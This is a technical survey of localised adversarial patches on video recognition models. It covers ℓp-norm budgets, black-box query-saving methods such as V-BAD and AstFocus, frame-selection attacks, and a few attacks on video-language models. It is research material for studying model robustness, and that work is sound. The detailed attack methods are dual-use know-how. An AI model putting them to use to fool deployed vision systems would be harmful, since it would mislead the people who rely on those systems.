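# Localised adversarial patches in video and the use of ℓp-norm budgets to keep them inconspicuous

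## What is a localised, norm-bounded attack on a video model?

A localised, norm-bounded attack makes a video model fail by changing a small part of a video by a limited amount. The model is usually a neural network that takes in a short clip and returns a label for the action in it, such as "bowling". "Localised" means that the attacker changes pixels only inside small regions, or patches, in some or all of the frames. "Norm-bounded" means that the attacker keeps the size of the change, measured by a mathematical quantity called a norm, below a fixed limit called the budget. Attackers accept these restrictions mainly so that a person watching the video won't notice the change, although a smaller or fainter patch makes the attack harder.

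Research on these attacks began with still images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to an image, sometimes too small to detect, can switch the label a classifier gives it. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) later published what they believed to be the first such attack on video, in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*. Video recognition models remain vulnerable, according to *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of classifiers that route their input through specialised sub-networks.

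### Two ways to build a patch

A colour video is an array x of T × H × W × C numbers, where T is the number of frames, H and W are the height and width of each frame in pixels, and C = 3 is the number of colour values per pixel. Each value runs from 0 to 255, though many papers rescale it to between 0 and 1. A clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels holds 602,112 numbers. A video classifier is a function F that takes such an array and returns one of K labels. The correct label for x is y. An adversarial example is another video, x_adv, that is close to x by some chosen measure of distance but has F(x_adv) ≠ y. The perturbation δ is the value-by-value difference between the two videos.

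To confine the perturbation, the attacker uses a mask M, an array of zeros and ones with a one wherever a pixel may change. Multiplying by the mask element by element (the symbol is ⊙) wipes out everything outside the patch. An additive patch puts noise on top of the pixels already there and limits its size:

x_adv = x + M ⊙ δ, with ‖M ⊙ δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm and ε for the budget. A replacement patch discards the pixels beneath it:

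x_adv = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

In the replacement equation, δ holds the new pixel values themselves. If a grey pixel has value 120 and δ is 8, the additive patch changes the pixel to 128, a barely lighter grey, while the replacement patch changes it to 8, which is almost black. Any replacement patch can be rewritten as an additive one with M ⊙ (δ − x) as the perturbation, so the two differ only in the limit ε, which restricts the additive patch but not the replacement patch. A replacement patch can give a pixel any valid value.

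The earliest work on patches replaced pixels. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier by "completely replacing a part of the image", without trying to make the change imperceptible. They trained one patch over many images, with random positions, scales and rotations, so that it would work in almost any scene, and then printed it as a sticker. The classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker was beside the banana. They argued that a visible patch is practical because many systems run without a person checking each input, and a person who does see the sticker may take it for art.

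Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) used the same replacement equation in *LaVAN*, for a square of 42 by 42 pixels near the corner of a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the picture. One version kept the patch to valid pixel values, and the other allowed values outside the range an image file can hold, which they compared to shining a bright flashlight into someone's eye. When they moved trained patches onto new images, the unrestricted version changed the classifier's original label every time, and the valid-pixel version did so 78.9% of the time. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper on defences, makes the same distinction between replacing a small area and adding noise, as traditional attacks do.

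That distinction became a convention when researchers began using patches on video. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, distinguish "perturbation-based" attacks, which modify every pixel but keep the norm small, from "patch-based" attacks, which only have to keep the change inside a small region. Their own patches imitate the viewer comments that scroll across online videos. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, divide the field the same way and use the replacement equation for their attack, STDE, which fills the patches with pixels from another video. So a paper with "patch attack" in its title most likely doesn't limit the strength of the noise.

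A bounded patch combines the small region used by one family of attacks with the norm limit used by the other, and is less common. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, study it in still images by adding masked noise to a central region. Wei and colleagues' early video attack also added masked noise, but the mask selected whole frames rather than regions within them. Brown and colleagues tried a camouflaged patch with a norm limit, but the limit kept the patch close to a starting picture chosen by the attacker, such as a harmless-looking sticker, rather than to the scene underneath. Such a patch can meet a tight budget and still stand out clearly from its surroundings.

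A paper may also state a norm budget but use a patch that doesn't obey it. *VidDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) attacks video-language models, which answer questions about a clip in words, and tries to make them give long answers that waste time and computing power. Its problem statement limits the largest change to any pixel value, but its main patch overwrites pixels and obeys only the valid pixel range. In a comparison on one model (Qwen3-VL-4B) and one set of driving videos, additive noise under the limit left answers at their normal length of 2.0 tokens, or word fragments, while the replacement patch lengthened them to 172.6. Long output is a different goal from a wrong label, so the result does not carry over directly to classifiers, but it shows how much an attack's effect can depend on whether it adds bounded noise or replaces pixels.

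### Measuring the perturbation

Carlini and Wagner give the general formula for the size of a perturbation v with n values:

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The ℓ1 norm (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm (p = 2) is the Euclidean length of the change. As p approaches infinity, the largest change dominates, so ℓ∞ is the size of the largest single change. ℓ0 counts how many values changed. Mean absolute perturbation (MAP) is ℓ1 averaged over the video.

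The table compares three ways of altering a toy video with two frames of three grey pixels each. In both frames, the pixel values are 100, 120 and 140.

| Alteration | Change to the six pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | MAP | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive patch in frame 1 | 0, +8, −6, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 14 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 8 |
| Faint noise everywhere | +4, +4, +4, +4, +4, +4 | 6 | 24 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 4 |
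| Replacement patch in frame 1 | 0, +135, −140, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 275 | 45.8 | 194.5 | 140 |

The additive patch is a smaller change than the faint noise under ℓ0 and ℓ1, but a larger one under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ budget of 5 would allow the faint noise but neither patch. An ℓ0 budget of 2 would allow both patches but not the faint noise, and would allow a patch that turns one pixel white and its neighbour black. A budget therefore means little unless its norm is known, especially since every measure in the table except ℓ∞ grows with the patch's area when the noise strength stays the same.

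Wei and colleagues measure video perturbations with a mixed norm, ℓ2,1, which is the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the individual frames. In the toy video, it is 10 for the additive patch and 13.9 for the faint noise, whereas under plain ℓ2 the patch is larger. Minimising ℓ2,1 therefore concentrates the perturbation in a few frames.

These papers use norms in different ways. Strictly, a "norm-bounded" attack sets a hard ceiling on the norm of the perturbation. Wei and colleagues instead add the norm as a penalty to the quantity they minimise, so the perturbation has no fixed size limit. The STDE attack searches for the smallest ℓ0 that still fools the model, which reduces the area changed but not the strength of the change. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, add blur, dead pixels or noise of constant magnitude to small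 patches of selected frames, remove what is unnecessary, and report the MAP of what remains.

Papers also differ in their units and in how they count changes. Carlini and Wagner use a 0 to 1 scale, where a budget of 0.05 corresponds to 12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale. For ℓ0, they count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, whereas counting the values separately could give three. Wei and colleagues average MAP over pixels, while Reddy and Gujral divide their equivalent by the number of colour values in the whole image, including those outside the mask. Carlini and Wagner also warn that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

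### Success, cost and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must give the particular wrong label that the attacker chose. The fooling rate is the percentage of attacked videos on which the attack succeeds, and researchers normally start from videos that the model classifies correctly. Researchers sometimes define success more loosely. For the weakest of their three methods, Reddy and Gujral counted a success when the classifier's confidence in its label fell by half, even if the label stayed the same.

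Video-language models do not choose their output from a fixed list of labels. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026), which studies models that describe driving scenes, measures success by how far the meaning of the description shifts, and such scores do not convert into fooling rates.

Occluded area is the percentage of the whole video's pixels that patches cover, so a patch that fills 10% of the frame in 4 out of 16 frames has an occluded area of 2.5%. The STDE paper by Jiang and colleagues also reports how much of the visually important region the patches cover, since a patch over the main subject disturbs a viewer more than one in a corner.

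An attacker's methods depend on how much of the model they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each pixel value. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only output scores, such as the probability of the top label, and must estimate a good direction by trial. In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the top label, so most small trial changes produce no visible response. Some authors use "black-box" for both of the last two settings. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) applies patches in the hard-label setting to models that combine images and language. An attacker can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model, without using the target model, and hope that it transfers.

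Without white-box access, an attack's efficiency is usually measured by its number of queries, which are runs of the attacked model on a trial video. Comparing average query counts across papers can mislead. The STDE paper averages over all videos and stops at 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, allow 300,000 queries and leave failed attacks out of the average, so a method can have a low average even if it often fails after many queries.

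### "Patch" as a shortcut for estimating gradients

The 2019 paper by Jiang, Ma and colleagues is also the main source of confusion over the word "patch". It introduced V-BAD, which they describe as the first black-box attack on video models. V-BAD first runs each frame through ordinary image classifiers and uses their gradients to get a rough perturbation for every pixel. It then divides each frame's perturbation into an 8-by-8 grid of blocks, which the paper calls patches, and queries the video model to estimate one weight for each block. For a 32-frame clip, it has to estimate 2,048 weights instead of a separate number for every colour value of every pixel. The attack applies the weights, takes a small step in the resulting direction, clips the result to the budget and repeats.

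The noise in this procedure covers the whole video, under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale. The "patches" need not be contiguous blocks. One variant assigned pixels to them at random and also succeeded every time, though it needed about 78,000 queries on average, compared with about 50,000 for the regular grid. With the grid, untargeted attacks succeeded on every test video after an average of 197 to 3,642 queries, depending on the model and the test set. Targeted attacks succeeded on 93% to 100% of videos and took about 34,000 to 84,000 queries. Because these figures are for full-frame noise, they do not indicate how well a small patch would do.

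### The usual test sets and classifiers

Most experiments use clips of human actions from three public datasets: UCF-101 (13,320 clips, 101 actions), HMDB-51 (about 7,000 clips, 51 actions) and Kinetics-400 (about 240,000 clips, 400 actions). The most common targets are C3D, whose filters span time as well as space, and I3D, which extends the two-dimensional filters of an image network into three dimensions. Others include SlowFast, TSN, TSM, and networks that process frames one by one and use a memory unit to combine them. C3D and I3D date from the 2010s but are still used for comparison. *FeatureFool* (2025) reports results for both on all three datasets, alongside attacks on video-language models.

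## Why confine the noise to a few regions and frames?

Attackers confine noise to part of a video for two reasons. Changing fewer pixels leaves less for a viewer to notice. It also shortens the search for a black-box attacker, who has to query the model repeatedly to find out which way to push each pixel value. Papers tend to give both reasons together, but either can hold without the other. For example, an attacker who can compute gradients has no queries to save but may still want to leave most of the video clean.

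A black-box attacker can also shrink the search while adding noise to the whole clip. *TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) computes each change as the product of four numbers: one for the pixel's row, one for its column, one for the colour and one for the frame. For a 16-frame clip at 112 by 112 pixels, this takes 112 + 112 + 3 + 16 = 243 numbers instead of 602,112. Using only the model's top label, the attack fooled C3D on 98.1% of UCF-101 videos after an average of 22 queries. So few queries allow little searching, so the simple starting pattern probably accounts for most of the attack's success.

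### Altering only a few frames

The 2018 sparse attack by Wei and colleagues, a white-box attack, looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ‖M ⊙ δ‖₂,₁ − loss(x + M ⊙ δ, y)

The loss is large when the model's output is far from the correct label y, so subtracting it rewards mistakes. The constant λ sets how heavily noise counts against that reward.

The ℓ2,1 norm adds up the lengths of the noise in the separate frames, so it pushes the noise in whole frames to zero. Suppose the noise has length 10 in one frame and length 1 in another. Clearing the fainter frame cuts ℓ2,1 from 11 to 10, but cuts plain ℓ2 only from 10.05 to 10. Each unit of length removed from a frame lowers ℓ2,1 by the same amount, however faint the noise is, so a frame keeps its noise only if the noise raises the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Under plain ℓ2, the reduction shrinks as the noise in a frame gets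 fainter, so faint noise remains in all the frames. The ℓ2,1 norm does not push individual pixels within a frame to zero, so a frame that keeps its noise can have it across the whole picture.

The targets were recurrent classifiers, which keep a memory of earlier frames. In several examples the noise had almost disappeared by the last frames, but the model still mislabelled them because its memory carried forward the effect of the earlier noise.

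Wei and colleagues controlled the number of altered frames directly by adding a mask that allowed changes only to the first few frames of each 40-frame clip. The frame counts below therefore come from the mask, not from the norm alone.

| Frames altered, out of 40 | Fooling rate | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Adding noise to eight frames was enough to fool the model on every video, and one frame was enough for more than half of them. The noise had to be stronger when fewer frames were used. The paper's definition of MAP leaves it unclear whether the average includes the clean frames. If it does, the one-frame attack changed the video more in total than the 40-frame attack did.

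Using fewer frames saves a white-box attacker computing time instead of queries. One optimisation step took 2.85 seconds with all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds with one. Wei and colleagues therefore also tried computing the noise on only the first part of a clip and putting the altered frames back into the full video. ℓ2 worked better than ℓ2,1 here, because ℓ2,1 left some of the few available frames without noise.

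The attack seems to depend on the model's memory. With 20 altered frames, it fooled three recurrent networks on 95.2% to 100% of videos, but it fooled a network that averaged its frames on only 87.3%. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, later tried the 2018 attack on three convolutional models, which have no such memory, and it succeeded on 68% to 81% of videos.

Altering a single frame works better when the attacker chooses the right one. I3D's first layers reduce 32 frames to eight, and the first layer relies mostly on the last of the five frames it reads at a time, so noise in every fourth frame has far more effect than noise elsewhere. SlowFast has two pathways, and only every fourth frame enters both. Hwang and colleagues altered only the most vulnerable frame and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. With full access to the models, they fooled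 I3D on 99% of 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos, SlowFast on 96% and a third network, ir-CSN, on 91%.

The best frame also depends on the video. *Sparse Adversarial Attack for Video via Gradient-Based Keyframe Selection* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) computed the model's gradient once, averaged it over each frame, and kept the frames with the highest averages. Compared with the fixed frames of the 2018 method, this cut the number of steps in untargeted attacks by 21% to 37% and the average noise by 26% to 41%, with every attack succeeding. Picking the frames that differed most from their neighbours took more steps than using fixed frames, so visual change was a poor indicator of which frames the model relied on.

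An attacker can even leave every original frame clean. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added a few closing frames with the words "thanks for watching" and put noise only on them. This fooled P3D, another convolutional network, every time on UCF-101. The average noise per altered frame was 0.02, compared with 0.20 when they attacked the original frames. That comparison understates the change to the video because it counts the noise on the closing frames but not the frames themselves, which are a large and visible addition.

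Chen and colleagues also looked for one noise pattern that would work on any video. Against P3D on UCF-101, a universal pattern on the closing frames succeeded on 98.4% of videos, compared with 20.7% for one on the original frames, although the closing frames carried more noise in this test (0.25 against 0.11). They then confined the noise to the lettering, which filled 11% to 16% of each closing frame. This still fooled P3D on 86% to 91% of videos, but it fooled C3D on only 7% to 29% and an Inception-based I3D model on 4% or fewer.

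### Why a smaller search takes fewer queries

A black-box attacker can't compute a gradient, but can estimate one. A common method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds a faint random pattern to the video, runs the model, then subtracts the same pattern and runs it again. If the correct label becomes less likely when the pattern is added, the attacker should move the video in that direction. With n patterns σᵢ, half of them negatives of the others, and a small scale Δ, the estimate is

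gradient ≈ (1 / nΔ) × Σ σᵢ P(y | x + Δσᵢ)

where P is the model's probability for the correct label y. Each term costs one query.

Random patterns explore a large space poorly. In a space of d values, k random directions capture on average about k/d of the gradient's squared length, if k is much smaller than d. Sixty queries test 30 directions, which capture about 0.005% of it for a 16-frame clip with 602,112 values. If the attacker changes only a 65-by-65 square in each of ten frames, 126,750 values remain, and the same number of queries captures about 0.024% of the squared length of the gradient inside those squares.

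However, the attacker gives up the gradient outside the squares. For a step of fixed Euclidean length, the restriction helps only if the squares' share of the gradient's squared length is larger than their share of the pixels. A black-box attacker therefore needs to identify which frames and regions matter, which can also take queries.

### Ranking frames and keeping salient regions

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, chose frames and regions with simple rules. Their attacker sees the top label and its probability. The attack starts from a second video with a different label. The difference between the two videos gives a direction, and the attack measures how far the clean video must move along it before its label changes. At each step, the attack tries 20 small random changes to the direction and turns towards those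 that reach a wrong label sooner.

Before this search begins, the attack builds a mask. It removes the change from one frame at a time and queries the model. If the label is still wrong and its probability high, that frame contributed little. The attack drops the least important frames first, keeping a smaller set only if the label stays wrong and MAP stays under a chosen bound. Within frames, a standard saliency detector finds the parts that stand out, usually the foreground, without querying the model. The researchers kept the most salient 60% of the frame in untargeted attacks and 80% in targeted ones.

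The table gives their results for C3D on UCF-101, where every attack succeeded.

| Noise allowed in | Goal | Median queries | MAP, whole video | MAP inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video | Untargeted | 17,998 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Selected frames | Untargeted | 16,292 | 4.09 | 4.36 |
| Salient regions of selected frames | Untargeted | 12,940 | 3.03 | 5.52 |
| Whole video | Targeted | 207,945 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
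| Selected frames | Targeted | 313,229 | 7.81 | 10.47 |
| Salient regions of selected frames | Targeted | 167,217 | 10.86 | 15.49 |

In the untargeted attack, restricting the noise to selected regions and frames reduced the number of queries by 28%. It also lowered the average noise over the whole video, although the noise inside the mask was 30% stronger. Most of the reduction in queries came from restricting the regions. Selecting the frames took about 12% of the queries, and about 40% in targeted attacks. With frame selection alone, the targeted attack needed 50% more queries than the unrestricted one.

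In targeted attacks, restricting both frames and regions saved about 20% of the queries but raised the average noise, even when averaged over the whole video. Wei and colleagues suggest that the salient parts of the clean video may have little to do with the label the attacker wants. A region can also be too small. In a tuning test on 30 videos, when they kept only 20% of the frame, the median number of queries fell to 8,770, but the fooling rate dropped to 90%.

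### AstFocus: learning where to put the noise

The heuristic attack settles on its frames and regions before the main search. Wei, Wang and Yan (2023), in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, instead revise both choices throughout the attack. Their method, AstFocus, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its choices. It has two such programs, called agents. At each step it does the following:

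1. The spatial agent chooses one square region in every frame from a grid of overlapping candidates. It takes into account the region chosen in the previous frame, so that the squares move smoothly.
2. The temporal agent decides for each frame whether to use it. Noise can go only into the chosen squares of the chosen frames.
3. The attack estimates the gradient inside those squares with NES, using 60 trial videos.
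4. It moves every value in the squares by a small fixed amount in the estimated direction and clips the result to the allowed range.
5. It checks the label. If the label is wrong, the attack stops. Otherwise both agents receive their rewards and adjust.

Both agents earn a reward when the gap between the score for the correct label and the highest score for any other label shrinks. The spatial agent earns more for squares that contain the outlines of objects. The temporal agent earns more for choosing close to a set number of frames and for choosing frames that represent the video well. Noise from earlier steps stays in place when the squares move, so the final perturbation consists of overlapping patches and can cover more of a frame than a single square.

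Wei and colleagues tested the parts of AstFocus separately on 20 HMDB-51 videos. They attacked C3D, aiming to make it give any wrong label. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

| Where the noise could go | Fooling rate | Queries | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the video | 73.3% | 3,662 | 6.37 |
| One chosen region in every frame | 88.3% | 2,670 | 4.21 |
| Anywhere in chosen frames | 93.3% | 2,757 | 4.53 |
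| Chosen regions of chosen frames | 100% | 2,227 | 3.35 |
| Random regions of random frames | 86.7% | 2,632 | 3.62 |
| Regions and frames chosen from the model's response alone | 76.7% | 3,780 | 3.62 |

Restricting the noise in both space and time cut queries by 39% and MAP by 47%, and raised the fooling rate. Restricting it in only one also helped, but less. Part of the saving in queries comes from fewer failures, since the averages include failed attacks. The unrestricted average is also hard to reconcile with the paper's limit of 15,000 queries per video, because if every failed attack had reached that limit, the failures alone would have brought the average to about 4,000. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the direction of the result.

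The last row comes from a test of the rewards. When the agents learned only from the model's responses, they did worse than random choice and used about as many queries as an attack with unrestricted noise. Adding the reward for object outlines raised the fooling rate to 91.7% and cut queries to 2,690. Much of the agents' skill in choosing regions therefore came from a built-in assumption that foreground objects matter, rather than from learning from the model's responses.

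The researchers also tuned the size of the squares and the number of frames, again on 20 videos. Size mainly affected the number of queries, which was lowest at 65 pixels a side, and made little difference to the fooling rate or MAP. Allowing more frames raised the fooling rate towards 100% and slowly reduced queries, but greatly increased MAP, so they chose ten frames as a compromise.

In a larger comparison on four classifiers and three datasets, with the 15,000-query limit, untargeted AstFocus attacks succeeded on 90% to 100% of videos and averaged 851 to 4,224 queries. V-BAD, whose noise covers the full frame, succeeded on 72% to 92%. The 2019 heuristic attack succeeded on only 30% to 58%, although it had succeeded every time in its own paper. The query limit probably explains much of the gap, because it is not far above the median number of queries the heuristic attack used in that paper.

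### Why less room can mean more success

An attack can improve when it has fewer pixels to change, because the difficulty of finding effective noise can limit it more than the amount of noise available. Any noise that fits inside the chosen squares is also allowed when the attack can change the whole video, so a perfect search of the whole video could never do worse. If the restricted attack succeeds more often with the same number of queries, the unrestricted attack must be failing to find noise that exists.

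White-box results also support confining the noise. Hwang and colleagues, who could compute exact gradients, needed faint noise in only one frame out of 32. A black-box attacker who spreads a rough gradient estimate over every pixel changes many values in useless directions, which raises MAP without making a wrong label much more likely.

The results for random regions fit this account less well. Random squares beat unrestricted noise on all three measures, although the calculation above predicts no gain because, on average, they hold no more than their proportional share of the gradient. The calculation assumes that the model responds linearly and that steps are of equal length, and AstFocus meets neither condition exactly. The difference in fooling rate is also fewer than three videos in 20.

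Restricting the noise stops helping when too little of the video is left to perturb. The heuristic attack began to fail when the noise was confined to 20% of the frame, and AstFocus succeeded less often when it could perturb very few frames. The attack is then limited by how much noise it can add, and a better search can't make up for that.

Search effort remains a concern in recent work. Ramesh Babu and colleagues also use one agent for regions and another for frames, and add a hierarchical search to narrow the choices further. *STROKE* (2026) builds its black-box attack from simple slanted rectangles because each query takes time, costs money and may run into a rate limit. The need to save queries doesn't apply to zero-query attacks such as *FeatureFool*, which uses a feature map (a model's internal response to an image) to fool C3D and I3D on more than 70% of videos.

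Tang and colleagues give a different reason to concentrate the noise when attacking video-language models. These models sample only some frames and then pool information across space and time. Pooling averages away faint noise spread over the whole video before it reaches the part of the model that writes the answer, so a strong local change is more likely to survive. This reason would apply even to an attacker with perfect gradients, but it favours noise that is strong as well as local, which conflicts with a tight budget.

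### Noise that appears and vanishes

Confining noise to some frames may make it easier to notice. Neighbouring frames of a video usually look almost the same, so a patch that appears in one frame but not the next creates a change that the original scene did not have. Haghjooei and Rezghi object to attacks on key frames for this reason, since the noise may look subtle in a single frame but the altered frame can stand out beside its untouched neighbours.

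Within the altered parts of the video, the noise from an earlier attack that uses reinforcement learning to choose frames averaged 9.99 on HMDB-51, compared with 3.72 for V-BAD's full-frame noise. An attack can therefore have a low average over the whole video but much stronger noise in a few frames. AstFocus reduces sudden jumps in position by using each square to guide the next, but its temporal agent can still switch the noise on and off between frames.

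How noticeable a change is depends on how long it stays on screen. At 30 frames per second, one altered frame lasts 33 milliseconds. In a test by Hwang and colleagues, 15 viewers rarely noticed a single altered frame in a moving video but easily spotted noise that flickered across all the frames.

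## What does an ℓp budget limit once the noise is confined to a patch?

The norm used for the budget determines how strong the noise in a patch can be. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each pixel value, so it allows the same strength in a small patch as across the whole video. ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets cap the total change across the video, so noise confined to a patch can be stronger than noise spread over every frame.

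### How the norms scale with area

Suppose that an attacker changes a fraction a of a video's N values, each by the same amount c. The norms of the perturbation are then

ℓ0 = aN, ℓ1 = aNc, ℓ2 = c√(aN), ℓ∞ = c

For ℓ2, the squared changes add up to aNc², and the norm is the square root of that sum. To compare a patch with noise over the whole video, fix the norm at the value it has when every value changes by c, and solve for the change inside the patch:

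change in the patch = c / a^(1/p)

If a patch covers an area of *a* pixels and changes each by the same amount, an ℓp budget of *c* limits that amount to *c*/*a*^(1/p). The limit is *c*/*a* for ℓ1, *c*/√*a* for ℓ2 and *c* for ℓ∞, since 1/p shrinks to zero as p grows. An ℓ0 budget limits only the patch's area, not how much each pixel changes.

The example is again the clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels, the input size that *FeatureFool* uses for C3D. It has 602,112 values. The table starts with noise that changes every value by 4 out of 255, then confines the noise to 5% of the area, which is almost exactly a 25-by-25 square in every frame.

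| Where the noise is | Norm held fixed | Change to each value | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | MAP, whole video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video | – | 4 | 2,408,000 | 3,104 | 4 |
| 5% patch | ℓ∞ | 4 | 120,000 | 694 | 0.2 |
| 5% patch | ℓ2 | 17.9 | 539,000 | 3,104 | 0.89 |
| 5% patch | ℓ1 | 80 | 2,408,000 | 13,881 | 4 |

Each of the three patches uses the full budget of the whole-video noise in at least one norm. A change of 4 moves a grey pixel from 120 to 124, while a change of 80 moves it to 200 or 40 and would make the patch a glaring square on a plain background.

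The gap widens as the patch shrinks. At 1% of the area, the ℓ2 budget permits a change of 40 and the ℓ1 budget a change of 400, which is more than any pixel can change. A mid-grey pixel can change by at most 128 before it turns black or white. On a grey background, this ℓ1 budget therefore no longer limits the attacker once the patch covers less than about 3% of the video, and an additive patch within the budget can do anything a replacement patch can do.

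The budgets commonly used for still images show the same reversal. For the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10, with values scaled from 0 to 1, *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the standard budgets as 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, these budgets allow each value to change by 8, 2.3 and 1 out of 255, so ℓ∞ is the loosest. Spread over a patch covering 5% of the image, they allow changes of 8, about 10 and about 20, so ℓ∞ is the tightest.

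One remedy is to shrink the budget along with the patch. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, scale the budget with the number of values d in the input:

ε_p = ε_∞ × d^(1/p)

They chose this rule so that a budget would allow the same change per pixel in every norm and at every image size. They did not write it for patches, but it extends naturally to them if we count only the values inside the patch, replacing d with aN. In the worked example, this cuts the ℓ2 budget from 3,104 to 694 and the ℓ1 budget from 2.4 million to 120,000, and every norm then permits a change of 4. A researcher who applies a full-frame ℓ2 budget to a 5% patch without this correction loosens the limit on strength by a factor of about 4.5.

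An ℓp norm does not depend on where the changed values are, whatever the value of p, so the mask rather than the budget determines whether the noise forms a patch. A 25-by-25 square in all 16 frames contains as many values as a 50-by-50 square in four frames, or as 10,000 single pixels scattered through the clip. If every value changes by the same amount, all three have the same ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, although a mixed norm such as ℓ2,1 differs between the first two.

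### How much a patch costs the attacker

The same scaling determines how far the noise can push the model. Let g be the gradient of the loss: for each value in the video, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. If the perturbation is small, the loss goes up by roughly the sum of each change times its gradient, g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Nδ_N. Hölder's inequality caps this sum:

g₁δ₁ + … + g_Nδ_N ≤ ‖g‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

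The norm with exponent q is the dual of the norm with exponent p. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. A patch leaves δ at zero outside the mask, so only the gradient under the mask counts:

largest first-order gain in loss = ε × ‖M ⊙ g‖_q

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the version without a mask, and adding the mask only removes terms from the sum.

An attacker can reach this maximum. Under ℓ∞, the best perturbation moves every value in the patch by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under ℓ2, it changes each value in proportion to its gradient. Under ℓ1, it changes only the value with the largest gradient, by the full ε. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations fall short of the true best attack by an amount of order ε², so halving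 a small budget cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

Now suppose the gradient has the same size γ at every value. Inside the patch, its ℓ1 norm is aNγ, its ℓ2 norm is γ√(aN) and its ℓ∞ norm is γ. With the same budget, an attack confined to the patch achieves a fraction a of the whole-video attack's gain under an ℓ∞ budget, √a under an ℓ2 budget and all of it under an ℓ1 budget. The table lists these fractions alongside the permitted changes from the worked example.

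| Share of the video in the patch | ℓ∞: change | ℓ∞: gain kept | ℓ2: change | ℓ2: gain kept | ℓ1: change | ℓ1: gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 100% | 4 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 25% | 8 | 50% | 16 | 100% |
| 5% | 4 | 5% | 18 | 22% | 80 | 100% |
| 1% | 4 | 1% | 40 | 10% | 400 (out of range) | 100% on paper |

An attacker who confines the noise to a patch keeps more of the gain only if the budget lets the noise grow stronger. Under ℓ∞, the noise stays faint, and a patch covering 5% of the frame loses 95% of the gain. Under ℓ1, the same patch loses none of the gain, but each altered value changes 20 times as much as it would if the noise covered the whole frame.

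Even 5% of the gain is far more than random noise achieves. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that adversarial changes add up because each has the right sign, whereas random changes mostly cancel. If every value in the clip moves by 4 in a random direction, the loss typically changes by about √N, or 776, times the effect of one value. A 5% patch with the right signs combines 30,106 effects of the same size, so it changes the loss about 39 times as much as random noise over the whole clip.

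The effect of a patch that covers a given percentage of the frame depends on resolution, however. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in many standard networks, before training, the typical gradient at each input value shrinks only as 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. Under a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the available gain therefore grows as √d, and by the same reasoning so does the gain from a patch that covers a fixed share of the picture. Doubling the height and width of a frame would double the gain from a 5% patch. They found the same growth after training, on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 pixels a side, though adversarial training weakened it and could eventually remove it. They tested image classifiers, so the rule is only a rough guide for video.

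### Where the estimate breaks down

Real gradients are uneven, and attackers place patches where the gradient is large. Under ℓ∞, a patch keeps a share of the gain equal to its share of the gradient's total absolute size, so a 5% patch over a region with 30% of that total keeps 30% of the gain. Under ℓ2, it keeps the square root of its share of the squared gradient, so a 30% share keeps 55% of the gain. Under ℓ1, it keeps all of the gain if it contains the single value with the largest gradient, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

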